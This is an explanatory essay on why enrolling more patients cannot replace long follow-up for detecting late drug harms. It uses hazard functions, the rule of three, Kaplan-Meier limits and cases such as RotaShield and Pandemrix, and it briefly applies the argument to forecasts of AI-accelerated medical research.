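# Why treating more people at once cannot replace long follow-up in medical safety

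## What do drug safety studies count, and what is a late harm?

Drug safety research studies which harms treatments cause, how often, in whom, and how long after the first dose. It usually measures evidence in person-years, each of which is one person observed for one year. Following a million patients for one year gives a million person-years, and so does following a hundred thousand patients for ten years. But only the smaller group can show a harm that starts in year six, because follow-up of the larger group ends after one year.

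Treating more people at once therefore speeds up the discovery of rare harms that come early, but helps much less with harms that come late. This matters for some forecasts that vast numbers of AI researchers working in parallel could fit decades of medical progress into a few years, especially in a fast takeoff (in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within months or a few years). Such researchers might run many more trials at once, but that alone would not shorten the years of observation in each trial.

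### The vocabulary

*Follow-up time* is the period from a person's first treatment to the last time anyone records their health. A woman who takes her first tablet in March 2020 and attends her last clinic visit in March 2023 has three years of follow-up, even if she stopped taking the tablets after a week. The time she spent taking them is her *duration of exposure*. Safety studies often give one of these figures when the reader needs the other.

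*Person-years* are the number of people multiplied by the average years of follow-up. Dividing the number of events by the person-years gives an incidence rate. Martin shows in *Incidence Rate Using Person-Time* that two deaths among 2 people observed for 50 years give the same rate as two deaths among 100 people observed for one year. The two groups are interchangeable only if the rate stays constant over the whole period, which it does not for a late harm.

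That is why the *hazard* matters more here than the average rate. The hazard is the rate at which an event occurs at a given time among people who have not yet had it, so it can change from year to year. Suppose a drug causes no cancers for five years and then two per 1,000 people in each of the next five. The average over the decade is about one per 1,000 person-years, which does not match the rate in any of those years. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, sketch some typical hazards, which are flat in healthy people, rising in leukaemia patients and falling in patients recovering from surgery. The hazard also falls in their own example of 825 women in Edinburgh with ovarian cancer. About a third of the women died within a year of diagnosis, and those deaths made up 43% of all deaths recorded by the end of follow-up.

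The hazard also determines the total risk. If H(t) is the area under the hazard curve from the start of treatment to time t, the chance that a person has had the event by time t is 1 − exp(−H(t)). Records that stop at time t provide direct evidence only about the hazard before t.

The *background rate* is how often the same event occurs in comparable people who did not have the treatment. For example, in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (2013), Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of trials of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug. About 36 in every 10,000 people in the comparison groups had a heart attack, and the drug multiplied the odds by an estimated 1.43, which means about 15 extra heart attacks per 10,000 people. No doctor could tell those 15 from the other 36, and a trial would need about 30,000 people in each arm to show the difference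 reliably. A harm with a negligible background rate is much easier to detect because even a few cases are unusual.

*Latency* is the time from exposure to a cause until someone can detect the harm. If a drug damages a cell in the first week and the resulting tumour first shows on a scan eight years later, the latency is eight years. For most harms, latency varies from person to person. The *minimum latency* is the shortest time after exposure at which the harm can appear in anyone. A *late harm* is one that appears, or becomes more frequent, only long after treatment begins.

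*Censoring* is the end of observation before an event has occurred. If a man has no cancer when a trial closes at twelve months, we know only that any cancer he develops will come later. Clark and colleagues list other causes of censoring: a participant may drop out of contact, or a different event may make further observation impossible. Standard statistical methods can handle censoring only if people who leave are as likely to have the event later as people who stay. This condition fails when patients quit because the drug is making them ill. Long studies are more exposed to the problem because they have more time to lose people. A study that loses 5% of its remaining participants every year has about 60% of them left after ten years.

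### Four kinds of late harm

Late harms come about in different ways, and a study that is well designed for one can miss another entirely.

Some late harms are delayed effects of a brief exposure. Ingenol mebutate, sold as Picato, was a gel for actinic keratosis, a skin condition. The European Union approved it in 2012. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,165 people used it during development, for three days at most. It left the market in 2020, after evidence had linked it to a higher incidence of skin cancer. Bouwman and colleagues attribute the failure to detect this harm to short exposure, but short follow-up seems a better explanation. A longer course would have tested a treatment that nobody intended to give, whereas detecting the cancers required examining patients' skin long after the third day.

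Other harms come from accumulated use. Hydroxychloroquine, which doctors prescribe for lupus and some forms of arthritis, can damage the retina, and the risk rises with years of use and total dose. To study such harms, researchers need long follow-up of people who keep taking the drug. They can learn little about ten years of use from ten years of records on people who took it for six months.

Other harms appear only after a later trigger or at a later stage of life. Certain chemotherapy drugs can injure a young girl's ovaries, and she may learn of it only when she tries to have a child or reaches menopause early. How long that takes depends more on her age at treatment than on the drug. Other triggers are less predictable. If a vaccine left some people prone to more severe illness when they later caught the virus, a study in a year without an outbreak would not detect the harm.

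Finally, a treatment can harm the next generation, most obviously a child whose mother took the drug while pregnant. The child never enrolled in the trial, so the person-years recorded for the mother do not include the child's follow-up. Researchers will miss the injury unless they also follow the child, and some injuries to a child's reproductive system would not show before puberty.

### What regulators know at approval

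Most published standards on this point go back to E1, a short guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), the body through which drug regulators agree on common technical guidelines. E1 covers medicines for long-term treatment (more than six months of continuous or repeated use) of conditions that do not threaten life. Under the European Medicines Agency's text, *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), developers should expect to treat about 1,500 people in total, including those who take the drug only briefly. Of these, 300 to 600 should take it for six months, and 100 for at least a year.

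The numbers are partly based on statistics. The six-month group is meant to reveal delayed events with a frequency of roughly 0.5% to 5%. An event that affects one person in 200 has a 95% chance of occurring at least once among 600 people, and a 78% chance among 300. According to the guideline, if none of the 100 people in the year-long group has a serious adverse event, the true one-year incidence is probably no higher than 3%. (At exactly 3%, the chance that none of the 100 has one is 0.97 to the power of 100, or just under 5%.) Even then, the rate of serious harm could still be 3%, which is high for a hay fever drug, for example. Duijnhoven and colleagues object that the guideline gives no reasons for choosing 300 and 100. That is slightly harsh, given the 3% figure, but the guideline's drafters conceded that the one-year number was "to a large extent a judgement".

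The drafters also relied on the empirical claim that most adverse drug events first occur, and are most frequent, within the first few months of treatment. This claim may be partly circular, because if few studies run for longer than a year, most of the events they find will occur in the first year. The drafters seem to have recognized this problem, since they called the information on duration incomplete and asked for more research.

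The guideline acknowledges that longer studies often have no concurrent comparison group, so researchers cannot directly measure the background rate in the studies where it would help most. It also calls for a larger or longer safety database when there is already concern about late harm, for instance from animal studies or experience with a related drug, but this provision does not cover late harms that nobody suspects.

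Bouwman and colleagues report that regulators have used E1 without updates since 1995, and the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E1 Population exposure* page lists it as the current effective version. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026), a report on that June's ICH assembly, does not mention a revision.

Duijnhoven and colleagues examined all 200 medicines with new active substances that the EU approved through its central procedure from 2000 to 2010. They used the public assessment reports to find how many people in the companies' submissions had received at least one dose of each medicine. The median was 1,708 for standard medicines and 438 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. For the 84 standard medicines for chronic use, the median was higher, at 2,338, according to Gaffney (2013) in *Clinical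 Trial Regulations Insufficient to Test Drugs Intended for Chronic Conditions*. About 80% of these medicines met the E1 numbers, but for 49 of the 84 (58%), fewer than 1,000 people had taken the drug for a year.

Medicines tested in more people before approval were not clearly less likely to be suspended or withdrawn later. By late 2011, regulators or companies had suspended or withdrawn six of the 200 medicines. The median number of people in pre-approval studies was 2,161 for those six and 1,694 for the medicines still on sale. The difference was not statistically significant, and six medicines are far too few to conclude much from.

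Duijnhoven and colleagues want the long-term group to grow to between 1,000 and 1,500 people. If none of 1,500 people had a given harm, the ceiling on its rate would fall from 3% to about 0.2%. That ceiling would still apply only to harms that occur during the period of treatment, so treating more people for twelve months would not reveal harms that first appear in year two. *Clinical Therapeutics and the Recognition of Drug-Induced Disease*, teaching material from the FDA, the American drug regulator, describes rare effects as "very difficult to detect" in trials before approval because the trials are small, and effects with a long latency as "impossible to detect" because the trials are short.

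Bouwman and colleagues repeated the European analysis for 2011 to 2023, with 498 medicines.

| | Approved 2000–2010 (Duijnhoven and colleagues) | Approved 2011–2023 (Bouwman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Median people studied, standard medicines | 1,708 | 1,787 |
| Median people studied, orphan medicines | 438 | 333 |
| Standard medicines for chronic use | 84 | 154 |
| Of these, more than 1,000 people treated for 12 months | 25 | 58 |
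| 100 to 1,000 people | 45 | 68 |
| Fewer than 100 people | 4 | 5 |
| No usable figure | 10 | 23 |

Bouwman and colleagues conclude that the share of chronic-use medicines falling short of the guideline rose from 20% to 46%. Most of that rise seems to come from how they handled missing data. The assessment reports gave no usable six-month figure for 57 of the 154 newer medicines, and Bouwman and colleagues did not count these as meeting the standard. Duijnhoven and colleagues had assumed that medicines with missing figures met it. Under that older rule, 29 of the 154 newer medicines (19%) fall short, close to the earlier 20%.

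Some of the figures are missing because some assessment reports gave only the cumulative exposure in patient-years, not the number of people treated for at least six or twelve months. A total of 500 patient-years could mean that 500 people took the drug for a year or that 6,000 people took it for a month.

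## What does treating more people reveal sooner?

Safety databases of the usual size miss most rare harms, even those that appear quickly. If a drug injures one person in 10,000 within a week of the first dose, a study of 1,700 people has about a 16% chance of including at least one case. Among a million users, there would be about 100 cases. If all the users start the drug in the same month, those cases will occur within about five weeks.

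### The rule of three

The 3% ceiling that the E1 guideline gives for a group of 100 people is an example of the *rule of three*. Suppose each of n treated people independently has the same chance p of suffering a certain harm during the study. The chance that one person escapes it is 1 − p, so the chance that everyone does is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the risk is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%:

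(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so np is about 3, and p is about 3/n.

| People treated, none with the harm | 95% upper limit on the risk | Period covered, if follow-up lasted one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | The first year only |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | The first year only |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 333,333 | The first year only |

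The last column never changes because the calculation uses no information about the hazard after the first year. The methods paper *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for groups of more than 30. For any report of zero events, it also recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many patients they studied "and for how long".

Researchers can also use the rule to calculate how many people they need to treat to detect a harm. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one person in 10,000, they need to treat about 30,000 people.

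The 3/n rule gives an upper limit, which can be far above the true risk. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance favours the rule even for assigning a frequency to harms found only after approval, which can make them look more common than they are. If a harm affects one user in 100,000 and none of the 1,700 people in the trials had it, the rule would give a figure of about 1 in 570.

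### Why background cases raise the numbers

The rule of three is little help when some people would have the event even without the treatment. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who had inhaled the painkiller methoxyflurane. If none had a liver event, the rule would have put the risk below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected a few liver events in these patients even without the drug, so they added comparison groups who had not received it.

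Suppose 10 in 10,000 untreated people have a heart attack within a year, and a drug causes one more per 10,000 among comparable people who take it. The table shows the expected results for treated and untreated groups of equal size. The last column gives the standard deviation of the difference in cases between the groups, which is roughly the square root of the total number of cases.

| People in each group | Cases, untreated | Cases, treated | Excess | Typical chance variation |
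|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 11 | 1 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 110 | 10 | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 100 | 46 |

The excess grows in proportion to the number of people, while the chance variation grows only with its square root. Even so, a study with a million people in each group would find a statistically significant difference only about 59% of the time. The usual target is 80%, and the number needed in each group is then roughly

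n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the risks without and with the drug. Here n comes to about 1.65 million. (The same formula gives the 30,000 per arm needed for rosiglitazone.) If untreated people never had heart attacks, 30,000 treated people would probably be enough to produce a case.

Very large populations are most useful for finding small increases in common illnesses. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* describes a retrospective test on European medical records covering 30 million people. The researchers could have detected the link between the painkiller rofecoxib and heart attacks about four years before the drug's withdrawal. But they knew what to look for, and a clinical trial had already shown the link, which people misinterpreted at the time.

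### RotaShield

The rotavirus vaccine RotaShield shows how well mass use can expose an early harm. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants. The United States licensed the vaccine on 31 August 1998, and infants took it by mouth in three doses. The vaccine turned out to cause intussusception, in which one section of the bowel folds into another and blocks it.

The trials before licensing had given a hint of this. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported five cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 controls in its 1999 report *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*. If vaccination did not affect the risk, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about 39% of the time. Three of the five cases had come within about a week of a dose, and the manufacturer listed intussusception on the package insert as a possible reaction.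 CDC's *Rotashield® Vaccine and Intussusception Submitted Questions & Answers* explains that these totals came from 27 trials of several candidate vaccines, and that only about 7,000 infants received RotaShield itself in studies before licensing.

Doctors began using the vaccine in October 1998. By the following June, the manufacturer estimated that infants had received 1.5 million doses. At no more than three doses each, that was at least half a million infants. In December, the national system for suspected vaccine reactions began to receive reports of intussusception. It had received 10 by early June, compared with four for all other vaccines in the preceding eight years, and 15 by 7 July. In 12 of the 15 cases, symptoms started within a week of a dose.

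CDC calculated that chance alone would produce 14 to 16 cases in the week after vaccination, and the reporting system had received 11 that could be compared with that figure, so the number was not alarming in itself. But doctors do not report every case, and the reported cases were concentrated in the first week, mostly after the first dose. Two other sources then also suggested a higher risk soon after vaccination. At Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, the rate in the week after a dose was 314 per 100,000 infant-years, based on a single case, compared with 45 in never-vaccinated infants. In Minnesota, the first-week rate was 292, based on three cases.

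On 16 July 1999, ten and a half months after the vaccine was licensed, CDC recommended suspending its use without waiting for proof that it caused intussusception. Larger studies then confirmed the link, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (2004) reports that infants were 37 times more likely to have intussusception three to seven days after a first dose than unvaccinated infants were. The vaccine caused about one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 infants vaccinated. More than 21 days after vaccination, the risk was the same in both groups.

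The short delay made detection much easier. Without the vaccine, about one infant in 100,000 has intussusception in a given week, so one extra case per 10,000 raises that week's total to about 11 times its usual level. Spread over a year, the same extra cases would have raised the total by about a fifth. CDC also credited the discovery to the event being distinctive and occurring soon after vaccination, and considered disorders with a delayed or gradual onset harder to investigate.

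Merck tested its own rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, on a much larger scale. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the design. Even with 60,000 infants, the researchers expected only eight cases of intussusception within the main observation period of 42 days after each dose. Enrolment could stop only when the data ruled out a tenfold increase in risk, which took about 70,000 infants. *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human–bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* reports six cases in the vaccine group and five in the placebo group during those periods.

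The trial lasted four years, although no infant needed more than a year of follow-up. Much of the remaining time was presumably spent on recruitment, which more study sites could have shortened. Heyse and colleagues estimate from simulations that a trial of the same design would have had at least an 85% chance of stopping RotaShield before it reached the market. But even 70,000 infants were too few to rule out a small risk from RotaTeq. The review *Childhood Intussusception* reports that studies done after licensing in some countries found one or two extra cases per 100,000 infants for both RotaTeq and its competitor Rotarix.

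Larger trials can also protect people who would otherwise take a harmful drug before anyone discovers the harm. In *Use Of Larger Versus Smaller Drug-Safety Databases Before Regulatory Approval*, Reed, Anstrom and colleagues (2008) built a hypothetical model of how many adverse events larger studies before approval would prevent among later users. They concluded that requiring such studies could be cost-effective. Twenty million patients took the five drugs withdrawn between September 1997 and September 1998, according to *Safety of New Drugs Cannot Be Known for Many Years* (2002), a press release from the American consumer group Public Citizen.

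### Pandemrix

Pandemrix was the main vaccine European countries used against the 2009 influenza pandemic. It increased the risk of narcolepsy, a chronic disorder that causes excessive daytime sleepiness and, in many patients, sudden loss of muscle control. This harm was rarer than the harm from RotaShield and took months to appear.

Finland started vaccinating against H1N1 flu on 12 October 2009. Nohynek, Jokinen and colleagues used national records to follow all 915,854 people in the country born from 1991 to 2005 (*AS03 Adjuvanted AH1N1 Vaccine Associated with an Abrupt Increase in the Incidence*, 2012). Of these, 75% received the vaccine, nearly all within about nine weeks. Between Christmas and the end of February, doctors referred 18 children to specialists who later diagnosed narcolepsy. The Swedish drug regulator publicized a possible link to the vaccine on 16 August 2010, ten months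 after the Finnish campaign began.

Nohynek and colleagues ended their main analysis the day before that announcement, because publicity could have prompted more parents of vaccinated children to seek a diagnosis. They found 9.0 cases per 100,000 person-years among the vaccinated and 0.7 among the unvaccinated, or about one extra case per 16,000 vaccinated people over roughly eight months. By the rule of three, a trial would have needed about 48,000 vaccinated children to have a 95% chance of including at least one such case, and Finland had vaccinated 14 times as many. Vaccinating so many children revealed the harm even though narcolepsy was not among the events that the European Medicines Agency had asked countries to watch for.

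Counting all the cases took much longer. Stowe, Andrews and colleagues (2020), in *Reassessment of the risk of narcolepsy in children in England*, returned to the question eight years after the vaccination campaign. The extra risk was confined to children whose symptoms began within 12 months of vaccination, and it was highest in the first six. But vaccinated children with narcolepsy typically waited about a year and a half from first symptoms to diagnosis, and some waited much longer. Including these late diagnoses raised the estimated risk from 1.9 to about 2.9 per 100,000 doses. The study found no significant increase in later years, though only 21 of the vaccinated children fell ill then. Although more than 30 million Europeans had received the vaccine, checking for a second wave of cases in the eighth year still required waiting eight years.

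### What surveys of approved drugs can show

RotaShield and Pandemrix were chosen as cases because mass use exposed their harms quickly. Surveys of many drugs show harms emerging more slowly. *Safety of drugs not known for years, study says* (2002), a trade press report, gives the main results of a 2002 JAMA study in which Lasser and colleagues examined 548 drugs approved in the United States from 1975 to 1999. Fifty-six of the drugs (10.2%) later acquired a black box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, or left the market. After allowing for the shorter records of newer drugs, the researchers estimated that 20% would do so within 25 years. Half of these changes came within seven years of a drug's introduction, and half of the withdrawals came within two.

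Downing and colleagues studied drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 and reported in JAMA in 2017 that the median time to a first safety action was 4.2 years. About a third of the drugs had such an action, according to the review *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*.

Neither survey separates harms missed because they were rare from harms missed because they appeared late, so these delays can't be read as latencies. Suppose a drug injures one user in 50,000 within a week, and 20,000 new patients start it each year. It would take seven and a half years to reach the 150,000 users needed for a 95% chance of at least one case. A common harm that first appears seven years after treatment would produce a similar gap between approval and warning. Treating 150,000 people at once would cut the first delay to about a week but would not shorten the second unless a few cases appeared unusually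 early.

Some of the delay also comes from slow decisions after a harm has been reported. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found that, for withdrawn drugs launched after 1960, the first report of a harmful reaction came a median of four years after launch, and the first withdrawal a median of ten years after launch.

In an editorial accompanying the survey by Lasser and colleagues, two FDA officials, Robert Temple and Martin Himmel, argued that trials of a few thousand patients inevitably miss rare reactions, and that reactions serious enough to change how doctors use a drug are uncommon. On their account, trials miss these reactions because they are rare rather than because they appear late, but the survey cannot test this.

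The drug industry objected more broadly. A spokeswoman for PhRMA, its American trade association, called the study "misinformed and misleading". She said the study's own data contradicted its claims that serious reactions commonly emerge after approval and that certainty about safety takes many years. Whether one drug in ten counts as "commonly" is largely a matter of wording, and she did not explain in her published comments how the later half of the warnings could have come sooner. She also complained that Lasser and colleagues had ignored benefits discovered after approval, such as those of cholesterol-lowering drugs. This is a fair point about the overall value of new medicines, but benefits that take years to appear also need long follow-up.

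## Why can no number of people show what happens after follow-up ends?

A larger study has less sampling error, but it has no records from after follow-up ends. Two drugs can have the same hazard for five years and very different hazards afterwards, and nobody could use five-year records of who had the event and when to tell the drugs apart.

### The proof

Suppose researchers follow people for at most T years. For each person, they know how long observation lasted and whether it ended because the event occurred. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) writes this record as (Y, Δ). Y is the time of the event or of censoring, whichever comes first. Δ is 1 if the event came first and 0 if censoring did.

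Now take two possible hazard curves for the same drug, h₁ and h₂, which are identical up to time T. After T, h₁ stays at the background rate and h₂ jumps to ten times that rate. As before, H(t) is the area under the hazard curve up to time t. Each person contributes one factor to the probability of the data:

- A person who has the event at time t, before T, contributes h(t) × exp(−H(t)).
- A person who is still free of the event when observation ends at time c contributes exp(−H(c)), and c is never later than T.

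Neither factor contains the hazard at any time after T, so each has the same value under h₁ as under h₂. The probability of the whole dataset is the product of everyone's factors, so it is also the same under both, whether the dataset covers a hundred people or eight billion.

So no statistical method can use these data to choose between the curves. A test that raises a false alarm about the harmless drug 5% of the time will also raise the alarm about the harmful drug only 5% of the time, because any given set of data is equally likely with either drug. If h₁ and h₂ are the only possibilities, someone who thought before the study that there was a one in ten chance of late harm should still think so afterwards. The upper limit from the rule of three falls as more people take part, but it applies only to the risk before T.

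Statisticians treat this as a standard result. *Proximal Survival Analysis for Dependent Left Truncation* (2025) describes the distribution of event times as "non-identifiable" after the maximum follow-up time, which means that different distributions would produce the same data. Researchers with five years of records should therefore estimate five-year survival and not ten-year survival. Drug regulators accept a version of this reasoning in ICH's E1 guideline, which includes a year-long group partly because some serious harms may appear only after more than six months of treatment. By the same reasoning, that group would miss harms that first appear in month 13.

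The proof depends on the two curves being identical up to T. Many slow harms cause a few early cases, and a large population can reveal those sooner. The proof also covers only records of the event itself. A scan or blood test might distinguish the two drugs before T, if someone knew which early change led to the later harm.

### Where a survival curve stops

Researchers usually present this kind of data as a Kaplan-Meier curve, which shows the estimated share of people who have not yet had the event. They calculate each step of the curve using only the people still under observation. Suppose 1,000 people start treatment and 10 have the event in the first year. The curve falls to 0.99. Another 390 people then leave the study, so 600 begin the second year, and 6 of them have the event. The estimated chance of avoiding the event in the second year is 594/600, or 0.99, so the curve falls to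 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98.

When the last person leaves without having had the event, nobody remains under observation. The fraction of remaining people who have the event would then be zero divided by zero, so the curve stops. Enrolling more people makes the curve more precise up to the longest follow-up, but doesn't extend it past that point.

The last part of the curve can also mislead, because it may depend on very few people. Gregory, Bolland and colleagues (1997), in *Cautionary tales of survival analysis*, used the records of 363 women in a breast cancer trial to redraw the survival curves as they would have looked every 30 days for nearly ten years. The early curves often ended in a false plateau, as if patients had stopped dying, because hardly anyone had yet been in the trial that long. As the trial went on, the false plateaus moved further to the right.

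A study of critically ill patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, shows how little brief follow-up can establish about later outcomes. In *Unsupervised Phenotyping of Atrial Fibrillation Using Variational Autoencoders*, an algorithm sorted the patients into six groups. In the group with the fewest other illnesses, the median follow-up was 5.3 days, and the researchers saw 10.2% of patients die within a year. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of one-year mortality was 51.2%, because the method assumes that patients who leave observation die at the same rate as those who stay. Without that assumption, the true figure could be anywhere from 10.2%, if everyone who left early survived the year, to 94.4%, if they all died. Watching ten times as many patients for the same few days would leave that range about as wide.

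Some researchers try to get past the end of the curve by assuming a formula for its shape. Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, work on cancer, where doctors want to know if patients who have not relapsed are cured. They write the survival curve as

S(t) = p + (1 − p) × S₀(t)

where p is the share of people who will never have the event and S₀ is the survival curve of everyone else. For a late harm, p would be the share of people whom the drug will never injure. Follow-up is sufficient if it can last at least until the latest time at which a susceptible person could have the event. If it ends earlier, people who will have the event later look the same as people who never will. Researchers do not know that latest time in practice, as *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*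 points out, and they usually just check whether the curve has a long plateau.

Silva-Resende and colleagues offer a test that compares the final height of the Kaplan-Meier curve with a model's estimate of p. If the curve ends well above p, more cases are probably still to come. They can also calculate how much longer a study should run. But they derive the test's properties by assuming the model is correct, and the model cannot be checked after T with data that stop at T. That assumption may be reasonable for a cancer whose course doctors have watched for decades. With a new drug that has not yet harmed anyone, there are no cases to fit the model to, and the curve is a flat line at 100%.

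### Equal person-years, unequal evidence

Two hypothetical harms occur only in treated people. Harm A affects one person in 10,000 per year from the first day. Harm B affects nobody for five years and then one person in 1,000 per year. The table gives the approximate number of cases in three studies of a million person-years each.

| Study | Person-years | Cases of harm A | Cases of harm B |
|---|---|---|---|
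| 1,000,000 people for one year | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0 |
| 200,000 people for five years | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0 |
| 100,000 people for ten years | 1,000,000 | 100 | 500 |

Over ten years, harm B injures five times as many people as harm A, yet researchers in the first two studies would see only harm A. If they followed a billion people for one year, they would see about 100,000 cases of harm A and still none of harm B.

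The difference comes from when people are under observation. Let N(t) be the number of people still in the study at time t after their first treatment. The expected number of cases is then

expected cases = ∫ N(t) × h(t) dt

For harm A, the hazard is constant, so it can move outside the integral, leaving the area under N(t), which is the total person-years. Only that total matters, so following a million people for one year gives the same expected number of cases as following 100,000 for ten. For harm B, the hazard is zero until year five, so person-years before then contribute no cases. Wherever N(t) is zero, the product of N(t) and the hazard is also zero, however large the hazard is.

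In its guidance to companies on assessing risk before marketing, the FDA states that the person-time approach relies on the risk being constant over the period of the studies. Its guidance for its own reviewers allows them to use person-time when the risk changes over time, but only if they split the observation into periods and calculate a separate rate for each. In the study of a million people for one year, a reviewer who split a decade into yearly periods would have a rate for the first year but none for the other nine, a gap that the single total of a million person-years does not show.

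Study planners still often use total person-years. For example, a graph in an FDA slide presentation on statistics shows how large an increase in risk a study could rule out, given its total person-years and a background rate of 2 per 100 person-years. The result is the same for 10,000 people followed for one year as for 1,000 followed for ten. This is reasonable for a harm like A, but for a harm like B the graph is informative only if the follow-up is long enough.

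An average rate can also mislead when researchers compare two groups. Bender and Beckmann (2019), in *Limitations of the incidence density ratio as approximation of the hazard ratio*, describe a trial of enzalutamide, a prostate cancer drug. Patients stayed on treatment until their disease progressed or a safety problem arose, which happened sooner on placebo. The median follow-up for safety was therefore 17.1 months with the drug and 5.4 months with placebo. Hot flashes occurred in 174 of the 871 men on the drug (20.0%) and in 67 of the 844 on placebo (7.9%).

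The manufacturer's submission included three comparisons of the same events:

| Measure | With the drug, relative to placebo | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of men affected | 2.52 | 1.93 to 3.28 |
| Events per patient-year | 1.19 | 0.87 to 1.63 |
| Hazard ratio | 2.29 | 1.73 to 3.05 |

Comparing the simple shares of patients who had hot flashes could exaggerate the harm, because the drug group was followed for longer. Dividing by patient-years adjusts for the longer follow-up, but it makes the harm almost disappear because hot flashes were most frequent early on. The placebo group's short follow-up fell mostly in that early period, while the drug group's average also included many later months with fewer hot flashes. The *hazard ratio* avoids this distortion by dividing the hazard in one group by the hazard in the other at the same time since treatment began. If a harm became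 more frequent over time, dividing by patient-years would make the group with longer follow-up look worse even if the drug did nothing.

Bender and Beckmann also simulated 7,308 trial situations, 1,000 times each. When follow-up was equal in both groups and no more than 25% of the control group had the event, the ratio of average rates was an adequate substitute for the hazard ratio. They advise against using it when the control group's follow-up is less than half as long as the other group's. They also caution about the enzalutamide result, because men may have left follow-up for reasons related to their risk of hot flashes.

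### What a hazard ratio assumes

Hazard ratios rely on a different assumption, *proportional hazards*: the ratio between the two groups' hazards is the same at every time after treatment. This is weaker than assuming a constant hazard, since both hazards can change over time as long as they change in proportion, but it has a similar effect. If the ratio never changes, the first year is enough to estimate it. Gregory and colleagues explain that, under this assumption, many people followed briefly count as being as informative as a few people followed for a long time.

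Suppose 10 in 10,000 people have a heart attack each year without a certain drug, and the drug has no effect on this risk for five years but then doubles it. In a one-year trial with a million people in each group, each group would have about 1,000 heart attacks. The estimated hazard ratio would be close to 1, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.92 to 1.09. Someone who assumed that the ratio stays constant over time (proportional hazards) would conclude that the drug never raises the risk by more than about 9%, although it raises it by 100% in year six. With 100 million people in each group, the interval would shrink to between 0.99 and 1.01, and the same assumption would make that person more confident in the wrong estimate for year six.

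The breast cancer trial shows how conclusions can change as follow-up gets longer. Between 1979 and 1985 it recruited 410 women with locally advanced disease. All received radiotherapy, and the researchers randomly assigned them to also receive chemotherapy, hormone therapy, both or neither. Gregory and colleagues compared the results after nearly ten years with what an analysis would have found about four and a half years after the trial began, when 83 of the 296 women with usable data had died.

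| Added treatment | Hazard ratio for death at about 4.5 years | Result at nearly 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | 0.62 (95% interval 0.40 to 0.95) | No significant benefit |
| Hormone therapy | 0.78 (95% interval 0.51 to 1.21) | Significant benefit |

The reversal for chemotherapy fits a ratio of death rates that changed over time. In the first 14 months after treatment began, fewer women died with chemotherapy than without it. Between 22 and 28 months, the death rate was higher with chemotherapy. At the early analysis, relatively few women had reached that later period, so the results mostly reflected the early advantage. An informal review at about that stage nearly led the researchers to stop the trial.

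Hormone therapy is a different case, because its advantage was similar in every period that Gregory and colleagues examined. The benefit probably became significant simply because more women had died by then, and a larger trial could have shown it sooner. Some of the reversal in the chemotherapy result may have been chance, because 83 deaths spread over four periods leave only about 20 in each, and the early confidence interval came close to including no effect. Gregory and colleagues acknowledge that comparing periods in this way has little power at an early stage, but they still advise long follow-up where possible, especially after a short and irreversible treatment such as surgery.

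### Age and time since treatment

Researchers can't avoid the wait by treating people of every age at once. Suppose they want to know how a drug given at 60 affects people at 70. If they gave it to adults of all ages today, including some 70-year-olds, then after a year they would have data on every age group, but only for the first year after treatment.

A one-year study of people of all ages would still have data on only the first year after treatment. The hazard can depend on both age and time since treatment. At age 70, someone treated at 60 has had ten years for a harm to develop, while someone treated at 69 has had only one. The proof applies separately at each age.

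Including older people is still worthwhile. If a drug quickly damages the kidneys of people over 80, a trial in 40-year-olds would probably miss the damage. The FDA asks companies to include elderly patients, particularly the very old, for this sort of reason. It treats long follow-up separately, recommending it for drugs that stay in the body for a long time, accumulate in organs such as bone or brain, or could cause irreversible harm such as cancer. For example, giving a woman chemotherapy at 34 can show how it affects her ovaries at that age, but not how a dose at age eight would affect them 26 years later.

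Demographers can estimate life expectancy without following anyone for a lifetime, by combining one year's death rates at every age from newborns to the very old. This works because the 70-year-olds have already lived for 70 years. Researchers could do the same with a drug that has been in use for a decade, by spending a year observing people who first took it anywhere from one to ten years ago. They can't do this with a new drug, because nobody took it ten years ago.

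That method can also miss people who died or fell ill soon after treatment, because they may never join a study that recruits ten years later. The people who do join can therefore be unusually healthy. Statisticians call this *left truncation*, and *Proximal Survival Analysis for Dependent Left Truncation* develops a way to correct for it when the reasons for joining late are related to the risk of the event.

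### When the number of patients grows quickly

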